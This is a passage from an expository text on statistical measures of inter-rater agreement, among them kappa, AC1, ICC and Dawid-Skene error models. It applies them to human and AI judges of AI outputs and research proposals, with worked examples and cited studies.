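*E* is how often the two raters would agree if they kept using each label as often as they do now but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than *E*. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so a 4 and a 5 count as closer than a 1 and a 5.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. If *D*ₒ is the average distance between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ the average distance between ratings drawn at random from the whole set, then

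alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

It works for any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and lets the developer choose how to measure distance.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) splits the variation in a panel's scores into three parts: variance between items, *V*(items); variance from some raters scoring higher overall than others, *V*(raters); and all remaining variance, *V*(rest). The ICC can also measure how well one rater's repeated scores match.

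ICC for absolute agreement = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest))

ICC for consistency = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(rest))

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) matches these measures to types of data. This is a simplified version of its advice, with examples from AI rating.

| Data | Example | Two raters | Larger panels |
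|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the output unsafe? | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa (an extension to more raters), ICC |
| Unordered categories | Fraud, malware or self-harm? | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered scores | Quality from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha, ICC |
| Measurements | Estimated hours of work saved | Plot of the differences | ICC, Krippendorff's alpha |

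One recommendation for the ICC is to use at least 30 varied items and three raters. Anyone who reports an ICC should also say which version they used, since the versions can give very different results.

Papers often describe a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged its ranges were arbitrary.

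### What a pair's score shows about each rater

Suppose half of a batch of outputs are unsafe, one rater is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, on safe and unsafe outputs alike, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their kappa will then be about

(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

Two raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time will get a kappa of 0.36, and so will a pair in which one is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. Two raters who are right only 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because they misread the instructions in the same way, will also get 0.36. A developer who sees only this number can't tell which pair they have. To estimate each rater's accuracy, they need at least a third rater and some further assumptions.

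*A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model. Kappa depends on how well each rater distinguishes the two kinds of item, how readily each says yes, and how common each kind is. It also falls as the gap between the raters' accuracies widens, so an excellent rater may get a low kappa simply because their partner is poor.

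The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is often false. Suppose Carla adopts Anna's rule about long appendices. The two will then agree on every proposal, giving a kappa of 1, although each is right only 55 per cent of the time. Ben is right 80 per cent of the time, but if his mistakes are unrelated to theirs, he will agree with each of them on only about 53 per cent of proposals. A developer who dropped whoever agreed least with the others would drop Ben. Raters can share mistakes because they had the same training, followed the same misleading cue or used the same AI assistant.

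### When unsafe outputs are rare

Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two raters each label 100 outputs as safe or unsafe and agree on 90. They disagree on the other ten, and each rater calls five of those unsafe.

| | Balanced labels | Rare danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 45 | 90 |
| Both say unsafe | 45 | 0 |
| They split | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
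| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

With balanced labels, each rater calls half the outputs unsafe, so *E* is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.80. When unsafe outputs are rare, each rater calls only 5 per cent unsafe, so *E* is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. The raters then agree slightly less often than chance would predict, so kappa is −0.005/0.095, or about −0.05.

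Statisticians call this a paradox because kappa is low even though the raters agreed on 90 per cent of the outputs. For a developer looking for unsafe outputs, the low kappa is a useful warning. The raters flagged ten outputs between them but never the same one, so they agreed only on outputs that neither found suspicious.

The same thing happens in real data. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each marked 95 per cent of question-answer pairs "agree" and gave the same label 90.4 per cent of the time, but their kappa was −0.011. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five AI judges labelled malicious prompts as requests for code or for knowledge. Their average agreement was 85 to 99 per cent in four of the collections, but kappa was uninformative there because nearly every prompt was a request for code. A batch made up almost entirely of one kind of item can't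 show whether raters can tell the kinds apart.

Long checklists also inflate agreement, because raters agree on every box that nobody ticks. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people marked news sentences for 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first person chose two types that neither of the others chose. Across all 31 boxes, this person still agreed with one of the others 84 per cent of the time and with the other 87 per cent of the time. Adding types that never apply would raise these figures further.

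### Proposed remedies for rare labels

One remedy is *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form as kappa but a different baseline. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet attributes kappa's paradox to a faulty estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no labels, AC1's baseline is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the two raters' combined labels that are "unsafe", so it can't exceed 0.5. Another remedy, *PABAK*, fixes the baseline at 0.5 whatever the labels. In the rare-danger example, AC1 is 0.89 and PABAK is 0.80.

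*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* argues for AC1 using diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, pairs of clinicians agreed 88 to 100 per cent of the time, but one pair had a kappa of only 0.565. Its AC1 was 0.757, closer to the percentage agreement. On Landis and Koch's scale, using AC1 instead of kappa would change the pair's agreement from "moderate" to "substantial", but Geijer and colleagues consider that scale inappropriate for AC1.

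But raters can get these higher numbers without reading the outputs. Suppose two raters each label 5 per cent of the outputs unsafe at random. They will agree on about 90.5 per cent of the outputs, which gives a kappa of 0, an AC1 of 0.90 and a PABAK of 0.81. Menzner and Leidner observe that AC1 and PABAK can both be positive when raters' labels are completely unrelated. *BanTMedQA* reports both measures but does not claim high agreement beyond chance. It kept only the pairs that both raters endorsed.

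It helps to report agreement on unsafe outputs separately. This figure is twice the number of outputs that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both raters. It is 90 per cent in the balanced example and zero in the other. However, it also depends on prevalence. If two raters each catch 80 per cent of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe ones, with unrelated mistakes, their expected agreement on unsafe outputs falls as unsafe outputs become rarer.

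| Share of outputs that are unsafe | Percent agreement | Kappa | Agreement on unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 76% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 | 23% |

The raters are equally skilled in both rows, but in the second, three-quarters of their flags are false alarms, which rarely fall on the same output. So neither a low kappa on ordinary traffic nor a high AC1 shows whether raters are competent. Kappa is also unstable when raters flag few outputs. In the rare-danger example, where each rater flagged five outputs, a single output flagged by both would have raised kappa from −0.05 to 0.16.

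Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main agreement measure before seeing the results, then reporting the raw agreement, how common each label was, and at least one alternative measure. A developer can also add suspicious outputs to the test batch until both labels are common. The resulting kappa will be more stable, but it describes that batch rather than everyday work. To measure how much danger raters miss, the developer still needs some outputs known to be unsafe.

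### Harsh and lenient raters

Two raters can rank proposals identically and still disagree about every score. Suppose Iris gives five proposals 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4, and Jon, who is stricter, gives them 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2. The correlation between their scores is 1, and so is the ICC for consistency. But their percent agreement is zero, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.68. If a proposal needs at least 5 to pass, Iris passes four and Jon passes two.

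For this reason, Geijer and colleagues warn against using correlation to measure agreement. They suggest a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two raters' scores for each item against the average of the two. For Iris and Jon, every point would show a difference of 2. The plot would also show if they differed only on weak proposals.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Comparing the correlations alone would not have revealed this difference. Trained people may differ much less. On a set of English essays, the models' spread was 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent.

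A rater's severity does little harm when that rater compares two outputs, because it affects both, but it matters when different people score different outputs. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, the harshest and most lenient AI judges of English conversations differed by 0.95 points. One system ranked first on a simple average of scores from other companies' judges, but third after the scores were corrected for severity. If two hundred proposals were divided among five reviewers, a proposal could win funding because it went to a lenient reviewer.

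Developers can estimate severity with a *many-facet Rasch model*, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used to study nine AI models that rated social media comments for hate speech. If *p*ₖ is the probability that a rater gives score *k*, the model for ratings of quality would be

log(*p*ₖ/*p*ₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

In this model, each output has a quality, each rubric question has a difficulty, each rater has a severity, and each step from one score to the next has a threshold. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this kind of model to human ratings of AI outputs, to separate the quality of the outputs from the raters' severity and their tendency to stick to the middle of the scale.

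The model can also show that a scale isn't working. On a question about violence, the thresholds for Sachdeva and Boudol's AI raters were out of order, despite a seemingly respectable alpha of 0.758. This means that the step to a higher answer sometimes required a less hateful comment than the step below it. The original survey's developers had found a similar fault in people's answers to a question about genocide and reduced its five options to two.

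Estimating raters' severity requires that they have scored some of the same items or are linked through other raters. Without outside standards, the estimates only compare raters with one another, so they can't show that a whole panel is too lenient. Sunkavalli used human-scored essays as anchors, and 30 to 100 of them were enough to remove most of the error that this correction could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model wrongly failed dropped from 56 to 10 per cent. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

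Being harsh isn't the same as being incompetent. Jon would be a perfectly good reviewer once the developer added two points to his scores.

### When all the proposals are similar

Like the CWS index, the ICC falls when the items are similar, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose the raters on a panel are equally severe and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the proposals' quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the developer has already rejected the weaker proposals and the standard deviation of quality is only half a point, the ICC is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20.

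One study of top-quality grant applications found no agreement among reviewers. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) examined full ranges of submissions to the US National Institutes of Health and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and shows that estimates of agreement based only on the better proposals are likely to be zero under many conditions. Such a zero doesn't prove that reviewers can't judge proposals at all. But low agreement on the top proposals is still a problem for a funder that has to choose among them.

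The effect can be large for a single rater too. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had an AI model check short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a reliability measure for sets of yes-or-no verdicts, was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the model's error rate fixed at 4.7 per cent, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The model's mistakes also clustered in particular questions and answers, and scattering them at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47.

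This makes the 53 per cent agreement on first ratings in *TASTE* harder to interpret. One AI model wrote all three proposals on each question. If they were often about equally good, even excellent judges would have disagreed about which was better.

### Training raters to agree

Developers often respond to low agreement by rewriting the rubric and training raters to follow it. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of feedback reports meant to increase agreement. Good training can clear up real misunderstandings, but raters will also learn any mistakes in the rubric.

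Suppose two raters each judge 80 per cent of proposals correctly and make unrelated mistakes, so they agree on 68 per cent. They are then trained on a new rubric whose author wrongly believes that comparing a model with its predecessor always counts as a control condition. After training, both raters misjudge all of the 15 per cent of proposals affected by this mistake, but their accuracy on the rest rises to 90 per cent. They now agree on about 85 per cent of proposals, but their overall accuracy has fallen to about 77 per cent. Seed questions by the same author would contain the same mistake, so someone else should write at least some of them.

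Raters can also agree more because a rubric covers things that are easy to see. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025), three experts answered 21 questions about supportive conversations. Their typical weighted kappa was 0.77 on whether someone gave practical advice, but only 0.29 on whether a response conveyed understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences. The same experts answered every question, yet their typical kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. In a rubric for research proposals, raters will agree more on "Is there a section on controls?" than on "Would these controls rule out the other explanations?", but the developer needs an answer to the second question.

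### What raters of forecasting rationales rewarded

In most studies of agreement, researchers can't check whether raters were right. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) could in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, because they studied written rationales for forecasts of world events whose outcomes later became known. The forecasts came from a US government-sponsored tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. In its last season, forecasters on a separate platform read other people's rationales on questions they had already forecast themselves, without seeing the attached probabilities. They rated each rationale's usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice from their training.

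The analysis covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, each with at least ten words and three ratings. Karvetski and colleagues measured a forecast's accuracy by comparing its squared error with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts. They also used the AI model GPT-4o to score each rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past statistics or showing extreme confidence. They then combined those scores into one number, using weights fitted to earlier seasons.

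The human raters didn't agree much. Among 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation 0.33. When the researchers reduced the scale to high and low, kappa fell to 0.12, although raters still agreed 68.6 per cent of the time.

| Correlation with accuracy | Average human rating | Combined AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (5,190) | 0.07 | 0.23 |
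| Forecasters with at least ten rated rationales (141) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The difference for single forecasts is clear, while the difference for forecasters could be due to chance (*p* = 0.097). The accuracy of a single forecast is hard to predict by any method, because even a good forecast of 10 per cent will look bad one time in ten. But the AI score shows that the rationales contained more information about accuracy than the ratings captured.

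Disagreement among raters probably isn't the main reason for the weak result. Each rationale received about 11 ratings on average. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is roughly *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is about 0.85 for an *r* of 0.33 and 11 ratings. The average ratings were therefore fairly reliable, yet they were almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Averaging removed much of the raters' individual noise but left the preferences they shared.

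One of those preferences was for longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its average rating and −0.03 with its accuracy. With all the features considered together, length had the largest weight in predicting ratings. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but raters hardly marked it down. They tended to like factual, concrete reasoning and dislike gut feeling, and both preferences fitted the evidence. They erred mostly in how much weight they gave each feature. Across all the features, the correlation between the weights that predicted ratings and those that predicted accuracy was just 0.06.

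The checklist may be partly responsible, because raters who reward a rationale for covering more of it will tend to reward longer rationales. In a second study, with different forecasters and 42,809 rationales, raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly better than the AI score's 0.16. The AI score was better at identifying accurate forecasters (0.46 versus 0.33). People may be able to recognise good reasoning, but a developer should check which features its raters reward before trusting their consensus.

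### When several ratings are defensible

Low agreement may also mean that a question has more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It can arise because an item lacks context or because the instructions don't fully define a term such as "toxic". A single rater may then consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable, but most rating tasks make the rater pick one.

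Suppose ten raters judge whether a proposal has an adequate control condition. Five think only "yes" is defensible, two think only "no" is, and three think either is. If the task forces a choice, the share who answer "yes" could be anything from 50 to 80 per cent, depending on how those three choose. Two raters with identical opinions may also appear to disagree, because one gives the proposal the benefit of the doubt and the other doesn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the underlying opinions unless raters have instructions for choosing when several answers seem right.

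One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A more general solution is to ask each rater for a *response set*, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply. The developer then calculates the percentage of raters who included each option. In the example, 80 per cent included "yes" and 50 per cent included "no".

A developer can score a new candidate by marking each option 1 if the candidate includes it and 0 if not, then averaging the squared differences between those marks and these shares.

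| Candidate's answer | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes only | ((1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.5)²) / 2 | 0.145 |
| Yes and no | ((1 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.5)²) / 2 | 0.145 |
| No only | ((0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.5)²) / 2 | 0.445 |

A simpler method is to accept any option that at least half the panel included. All three candidates then pass. To measure agreement within a panel, Krippendorff's alpha can use a distance between sets, such as the fraction of the options chosen by either rater that only one of them chose. "Yes" and "yes or no" would then be 0.5 apart instead of in complete disagreement.

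Guerdan and colleagues tested these ideas on 11 rating tasks, with eight commercial AI models as the candidates and people's ratings as the standard. Selecting a model by its agreement with forced choices sometimes gave a judge 30 per cent worse than selecting by response sets. For toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, but the best model by response sets was Mistral Small, which ranked second from last under forced choice. Human candidates might differ less in how they settle borderline cases, but a developer could run the same comparison on them.

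Response sets have weaknesses too. A candidate who always ticks both options would avoid large errors on arguable proposals, so the test needs plenty of clear-cut ones, where ticking both is a mistake. The panel may also be wrong about which answers are defensible. Raters who don't know that a missing control is fatal may consider both answers reasonable. The developer can separate such cases from real ambiguity by asking raters for the interpretation behind each option. Another reviewer can then check an explanation such as "Yes, if the comparison in the appendix used the same prompts."

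## Estimating each rater's skill from the pattern of agreement

The rate at which two raters agree doesn't show which of them is better. A developer with three or more raters has more evidence, because someone who agrees with most of the others is usually more skilled than someone who agrees with nobody. Several methods use this idea to score each rater without an answer key. They work well when raters make different mistakes, but can fail badly when many raters make the same one.

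### Decision similarity

The simplest score is *decision similarity*, a rater's average percentage agreement with every other rater in the pool. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, begin their case for it by comparing each rater with a single benchmark rater on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a rater is right with probability *p*ᵢ, the benchmark is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

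expected agreement = *p*ᵢ*p* + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*)

If one candidate's accuracy is higher than another's by *d*, their expected agreement with the benchmark differs by *d*(2*p* − 1). The better candidate therefore agrees more often only if *p* is above one half. If the benchmark is usually wrong, the order reverses.

| | Benchmark right 70% of the time | Benchmark right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
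| Candidate right 90% of the time | 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% | 0.36 + 0.06 = 42% |
| Candidate right 60% of the time | 0.42 + 0.12 = 54% | 0.24 + 0.24 = 48% |

A developer may not know whether any particular rater beats chance, so Kurvers and colleagues replace the benchmark with the whole pool. For two candidates in a pool of *N*, the expected gap in decision similarity is

*d* × (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) × (2*m* − 1)

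where *m* is the average accuracy of everyone else. Suppose two of the five reviewers differ in accuracy by 30 points and the other three are right 70 per cent of the time on average. Their similarity scores should differ by 9 points, which is less than two proposals in a batch of 20, so luck could easily hide it. If the other three are right only 55 per cent of the time, the expected gap shrinks to about 2 points. The method is weakest on the hardest questions, where developers most need it.

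### Evidence from medicine, forecasting and general knowledge

Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four existing datasets with known answers. In each one, they ranked people by decision similarity and by accuracy and compared the rankings.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Spotting melanoma in images of skin lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
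| Forecasting world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Judging which of two US cities is larger | 99 members of a student research pool | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are far stronger than the link between status and accuracy in Burgman's workshops. The most accurate people gave similar answers, while the least accurate differed both from them and from each other, because there are many ways to be wrong.

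The correlations used the same cases to measure similarity and accuracy, so they can't show a developer whether similarity predicts future accuracy. To test this, Kurvers and colleagues selected people by their similarity on up to 60 randomly chosen cases, then measured their accuracy on other cases. Even people in the top half for similarity did substantially better than average, and those in the top 5 per cent did better still. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify strong performers reliably. Groups of three whose members agreed more with one another also made more accurate majority decisions, contrary to the common advice to seek out people who disagree.

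But Kurvers and colleagues found that similarity correlated with accuracy only on cases where the majority was right. The majority was right on most cases, so the method picked people who did well overall, but not people who could solve the cases most others got wrong.

Careless raters can also score highest when one label is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of outputs are unsafe, and competent raters catch 80 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of safe outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, two competent raters will agree on about 89 per cent of outputs. A rater who calls everything safe without reading it will agree with each of them on about 91 per cent, and so will get the highest similarity score in the pool. This rater is also right 95 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the competent raters, so the problem is using a single accuracy figure when missing an unsafe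 output matters more than a false alarm.

### Working out accuracy from three agreement rates

Decision similarity ranks raters but doesn't estimate how often they are right. *Cultural consensus theory* does. Anthropologists developed it to find out what a community believes and which of its members know those beliefs best. In its simplest form, each person knows the answer to some share of the questions and guesses the rest. On yes-or-no questions, someone who is right with probability *a* must know a share *x* = 2*a* − 1. If two people's mistakes are unrelated and they agree on a share *S* of the questions, then

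2*S* − 1 = *x*₁*x*₂

One pair gives one equation with two unknowns. Three people form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three. Writing *c*₁₂ for 2*S* − 1 between the first and second person, and so on,

*x*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃

Suppose Leo agrees with Kate on 74 per cent of proposals and with Mia on 66 per cent, while Kate and Mia agree on 62 per cent. The three values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Leo, *x*² is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.64, so *x* is 0.8 and Leo is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, gives 80 per cent for Kate and 70 per cent for Mia.

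However, *x* could also be −0.8, because 0.64 has two square roots. Leo would then be right only 10 per cent of the time, Kate 20 per cent and Mia 30 per cent, and they would agree with one another exactly as often as if *x* were 0.8. No amount of agreement data can rule this out. The developer has to assume that the pool is better than chance, or check a few answers.

Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, applied consensus theory to people reading elbow X-rays and compared its estimates with follow-up data on the patients. They also ran it on 1,200 simulated datasets. The theory assumes that each rater recognises positive and negative cases equally well, but when the raters were highly competent, it recovered their competence and the diagnoses well even if they favoured one answer. This offers only limited reassurance to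 a developer who is unsure whether the raters are competent.

The theory's origin matters for value-laden tasks. When raters report a community's norms, the shared answer is almost by definition the correct one, so agreeing with it is a reasonable measure of competence. But whether an experiment has an adequate control condition doesn't depend on what reviewers believe.

### Dawid and Skene's error matrices

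The best-known model of this type comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), each rater has an *error matrix*, a table showing how often they give each label to items of each true category. For yes-or-no labels, the matrix can be summarised by a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. The rater who calls everything safe would have a miss rate of 100 per cent, which was not visible from percentage agreement.

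The model has to estimate the error matrices and the true answers together. If the developer knew the answers, it would be easy to count each rater's errors. If the developer knew the error rates, it would be easy to work out the most likely answers. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the answers and alternates between two calculations:

rate at which a rater labels *g* items as *h* = Σ *P*(item is *g*) over the items they labelled *h* / Σ *P*(item is *g*) over all the items they labelled

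*P*(item is *g*) ∝ overall share of *g* × the product of each rater's rate of giving the label they gave when the truth is *g*

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives a small real example. Three experienced readers independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Their verdicts can combine in only eight ways. The last column shows the result of the first round of calculation.

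| Who reported thickening | Men | Majority verdict | Estimated chance of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | No | 0.03% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | No | 10% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | No | 2% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | No | 10% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 90% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 98% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 90% |
| All three | 34 | Yes | 99.97% |

The calculation starts by treating the majority verdict as correct, which counts 76 men as having thickening and 1,616 as not having it. Reader 2 reported no thickening in 19 of the 76, a miss rate of 25 per cent, and reported thickening in 59 of the 1,616, a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent. Readers 1 and 3 have miss rates of 14 and 16 per cent, and false-alarm rates of 1.4 and 1.3 per cent.

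The next step uses these rates to estimate each man's chance of having thickening. Reader 3 alone flagged 21 men. If one of these men has thickening, Readers 1 and 2 both missed it and Reader 3 caught it. The probability of a man having thickening and the readers responding this way is 0.045 × 0.145 × 0.25 × 0.842, or about 0.0014. If he doesn't have it, Readers 1 and 2 were right and Reader 3 raised a false alarm. The probability of that combination is 0.955 × 0.986 × 0.963 × 0.013, or about 0.0118. The first probability is 10 per cent of the sum of the two, so a man flagged only by Reader 3 has a 10 per cent chance of thickening. A man flagged only by Reader 2 has just a 2 per cent chance, because Reader 2 raises more false alarms.

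The model then counts errors again, treating each of those 21 men as one-tenth of a case. Reader 2's miss rate rises from 25 to 30 per cent, because some men whom the majority cleared probably did have thickening. Further rounds change the figures less and less. Walter and Irwig's final estimates are miss rates of 24, 36 and 25 per cent, with thickening in 5.4 per cent of the men. By these estimates, all three readers missed more cases than the majority verdicts implied. *As if sand were stone* similarly found that agreement with the majority overestimated raters' accuracy, compared with an external reference.

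Even with 1,692 X-rays, Reader 2's miss rate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had anything to detect. The difference in false alarms is much clearer, at 3.5 per cent for Reader 2 against about 1 per cent for the others. A developer with 200 proposals, ten of them fatally flawed, could learn very little about which raters miss the flaws.

The model's answer can also differ from the majority's. *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an expert labels a text's sentiment as positive and two other people label it negative. One of the two says "negative" at least half the time whatever the truth, and the other labels at random. The expert almost never says "positive" wrongly, so the model puts the chance that the text is positive at 93 per cent. In Zhao's simulation with 80 items, the model was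 right 79 per cent of the time and majority voting 71 per cent. The advantage almost disappeared when a fairly good labeller replaced the random one.

### What the estimates require

Without further assumptions, the method needs at least three raters per item. With *R* raters and yes-or-no labels, the model has 2*R* + 1 unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each rater, and the overall share of positive items. The frequencies of the different combinations of verdicts provide 2^*R* − 1 independent facts. Two raters therefore provide only three facts for five unknowns. Three raters provide seven facts for seven unknowns, and four provide fifteen for nine. A developer who sends each proposal to only two reviewers to save money can't use the method in this form.

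Longer rating scales need more data. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated every patient three times. Each anaesthetist's matrix has 12 free error rates, so the model had to estimate 60 from 45 patients. Some estimates were exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, regard as implausible. An error rate of zero is also dangerous because it lets one rater's label rule out an answer regardless of the other raters' labels.

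Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting with a weak assumption about every rater, equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings, 60 per cent of them correct. When there are few categories, this also builds in the assumption that raters are probably better than chance, which helps the model avoid the mirror-image solution where everyone is usually wrong. The starting guess matters too, because the procedure may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that a single round can be enough if the starting guess is good enough and the model's assumptions hold.

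The most important assumption is that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If a proposal is flawed, knowing that Ben missed the flaw should not help us predict whether Kate did. But some flaws are harder to see than others, so raters tend to miss the same ones. Suppose three raters are always right about easy proposals and right 60 per cent of the time about hard ones, and half the proposals are hard. Each rater is right 80 per cent of the time overall. Any two of them agree on all the easy proposals and 52 per cent of the hard ones, or 76 per cent of all proposals. Putting 76 per cent into the consensus formula gives an accuracy of 86 per cent, which overestimates the raters' skill even though none of them influenced another.

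*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model to let items differ in difficulty and in how well they separate good raters from bad. This accounts for one cause of shared mistakes, but the extended model needs more data and still assumes the remaining errors are independent.

### When raters share mistakes

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends the independence assumption by arguing that people who label data online don't influence each other, because they usually don't know each other and often live far apart. This rules out copying, but Anna and Carla could both approve proposals with long appendices even if they lived on different continents.

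If they do, they agree on everything, while Ben agrees with each of them on 53 per cent of proposals. The consensus formula gives Anna an *x*² of 1 × 0.06/0.06, which is 1, so she appears to be right every time instead of 55 per cent of the time, and so does Carla. With only the three agreement rates, the developer would conclude that Ben, the best rater, was right 53 per cent of the time instead of 80.

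Walter and Irwig point out that the same thing may have happened with the X-rays. Reader 2 may have been less accurate, or may have used different criteria. But the results would look similar if Readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. They warn that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways, which can make an independent colleague look less skilled.

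*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) shows that peer agreement can catch some problems with AI judges but not others. It had four models score answers to coding and summarisation tasks, then weighted each judge by its average agreement with the panel. It measured success by the correlation between the panel's scores and automatic measures of how closely each answer matched a reference answer.

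| Panel | Simple average | Weighted by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four original judges | 0.238 | 0.246 |
| Plus one random judge, one constant judge and one that scored backwards | 0.126 | 0.228 |
| Original four plus six random judges | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The weighting gave the broken judges almost no influence. Six random judges outnumbered the four original ones but did no harm, because random scores don't agree with each other. For the original panel, however, weighting barely improved on a simple average, and a version of Dawid and Skene's model did worse than both, with a correlation of 0.178. That version had to sort the scores into categories first, which loses information. All the correlations are low, perhaps partly because closeness to a reference answer is a poor measure of quality.

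Apartsin and Aperstein then added five bad judges that all made the same systematic error. The five outnumbered the four good judges, and the method treated their shared error as the truth and the good judges' scores as mistakes. It gave the bad judges all the weight, which reversed the ranking.

Raters who share a bad rule can have the highest average decision similarity even when they are a minority. Suppose four good raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, and Anna and Carla, who share a bad rule, join them. The good raters agree with one another on 68 per cent of proposals and with Anna and Carla on 53 per cent, so they each average 62.0 per cent. Anna and Carla each average 62.4 per cent, because their perfect agreement with each other makes up for their poor agreement with everybody else. If five people shared the rule instead of two, they would each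 average 77 per cent and the four good raters 59 per cent.

Kurvers and colleagues simulated raters with related mistakes, and similarity still predicted accuracy in nearly every case where the pool was better than chance. But every simulated rater followed the same opinion leader to the same degree, so no subgroup gained an advantage. They acknowledge that the method can fail when some subgroups' answers are more closely related than others', although they saw no sign of this in their four datasets.

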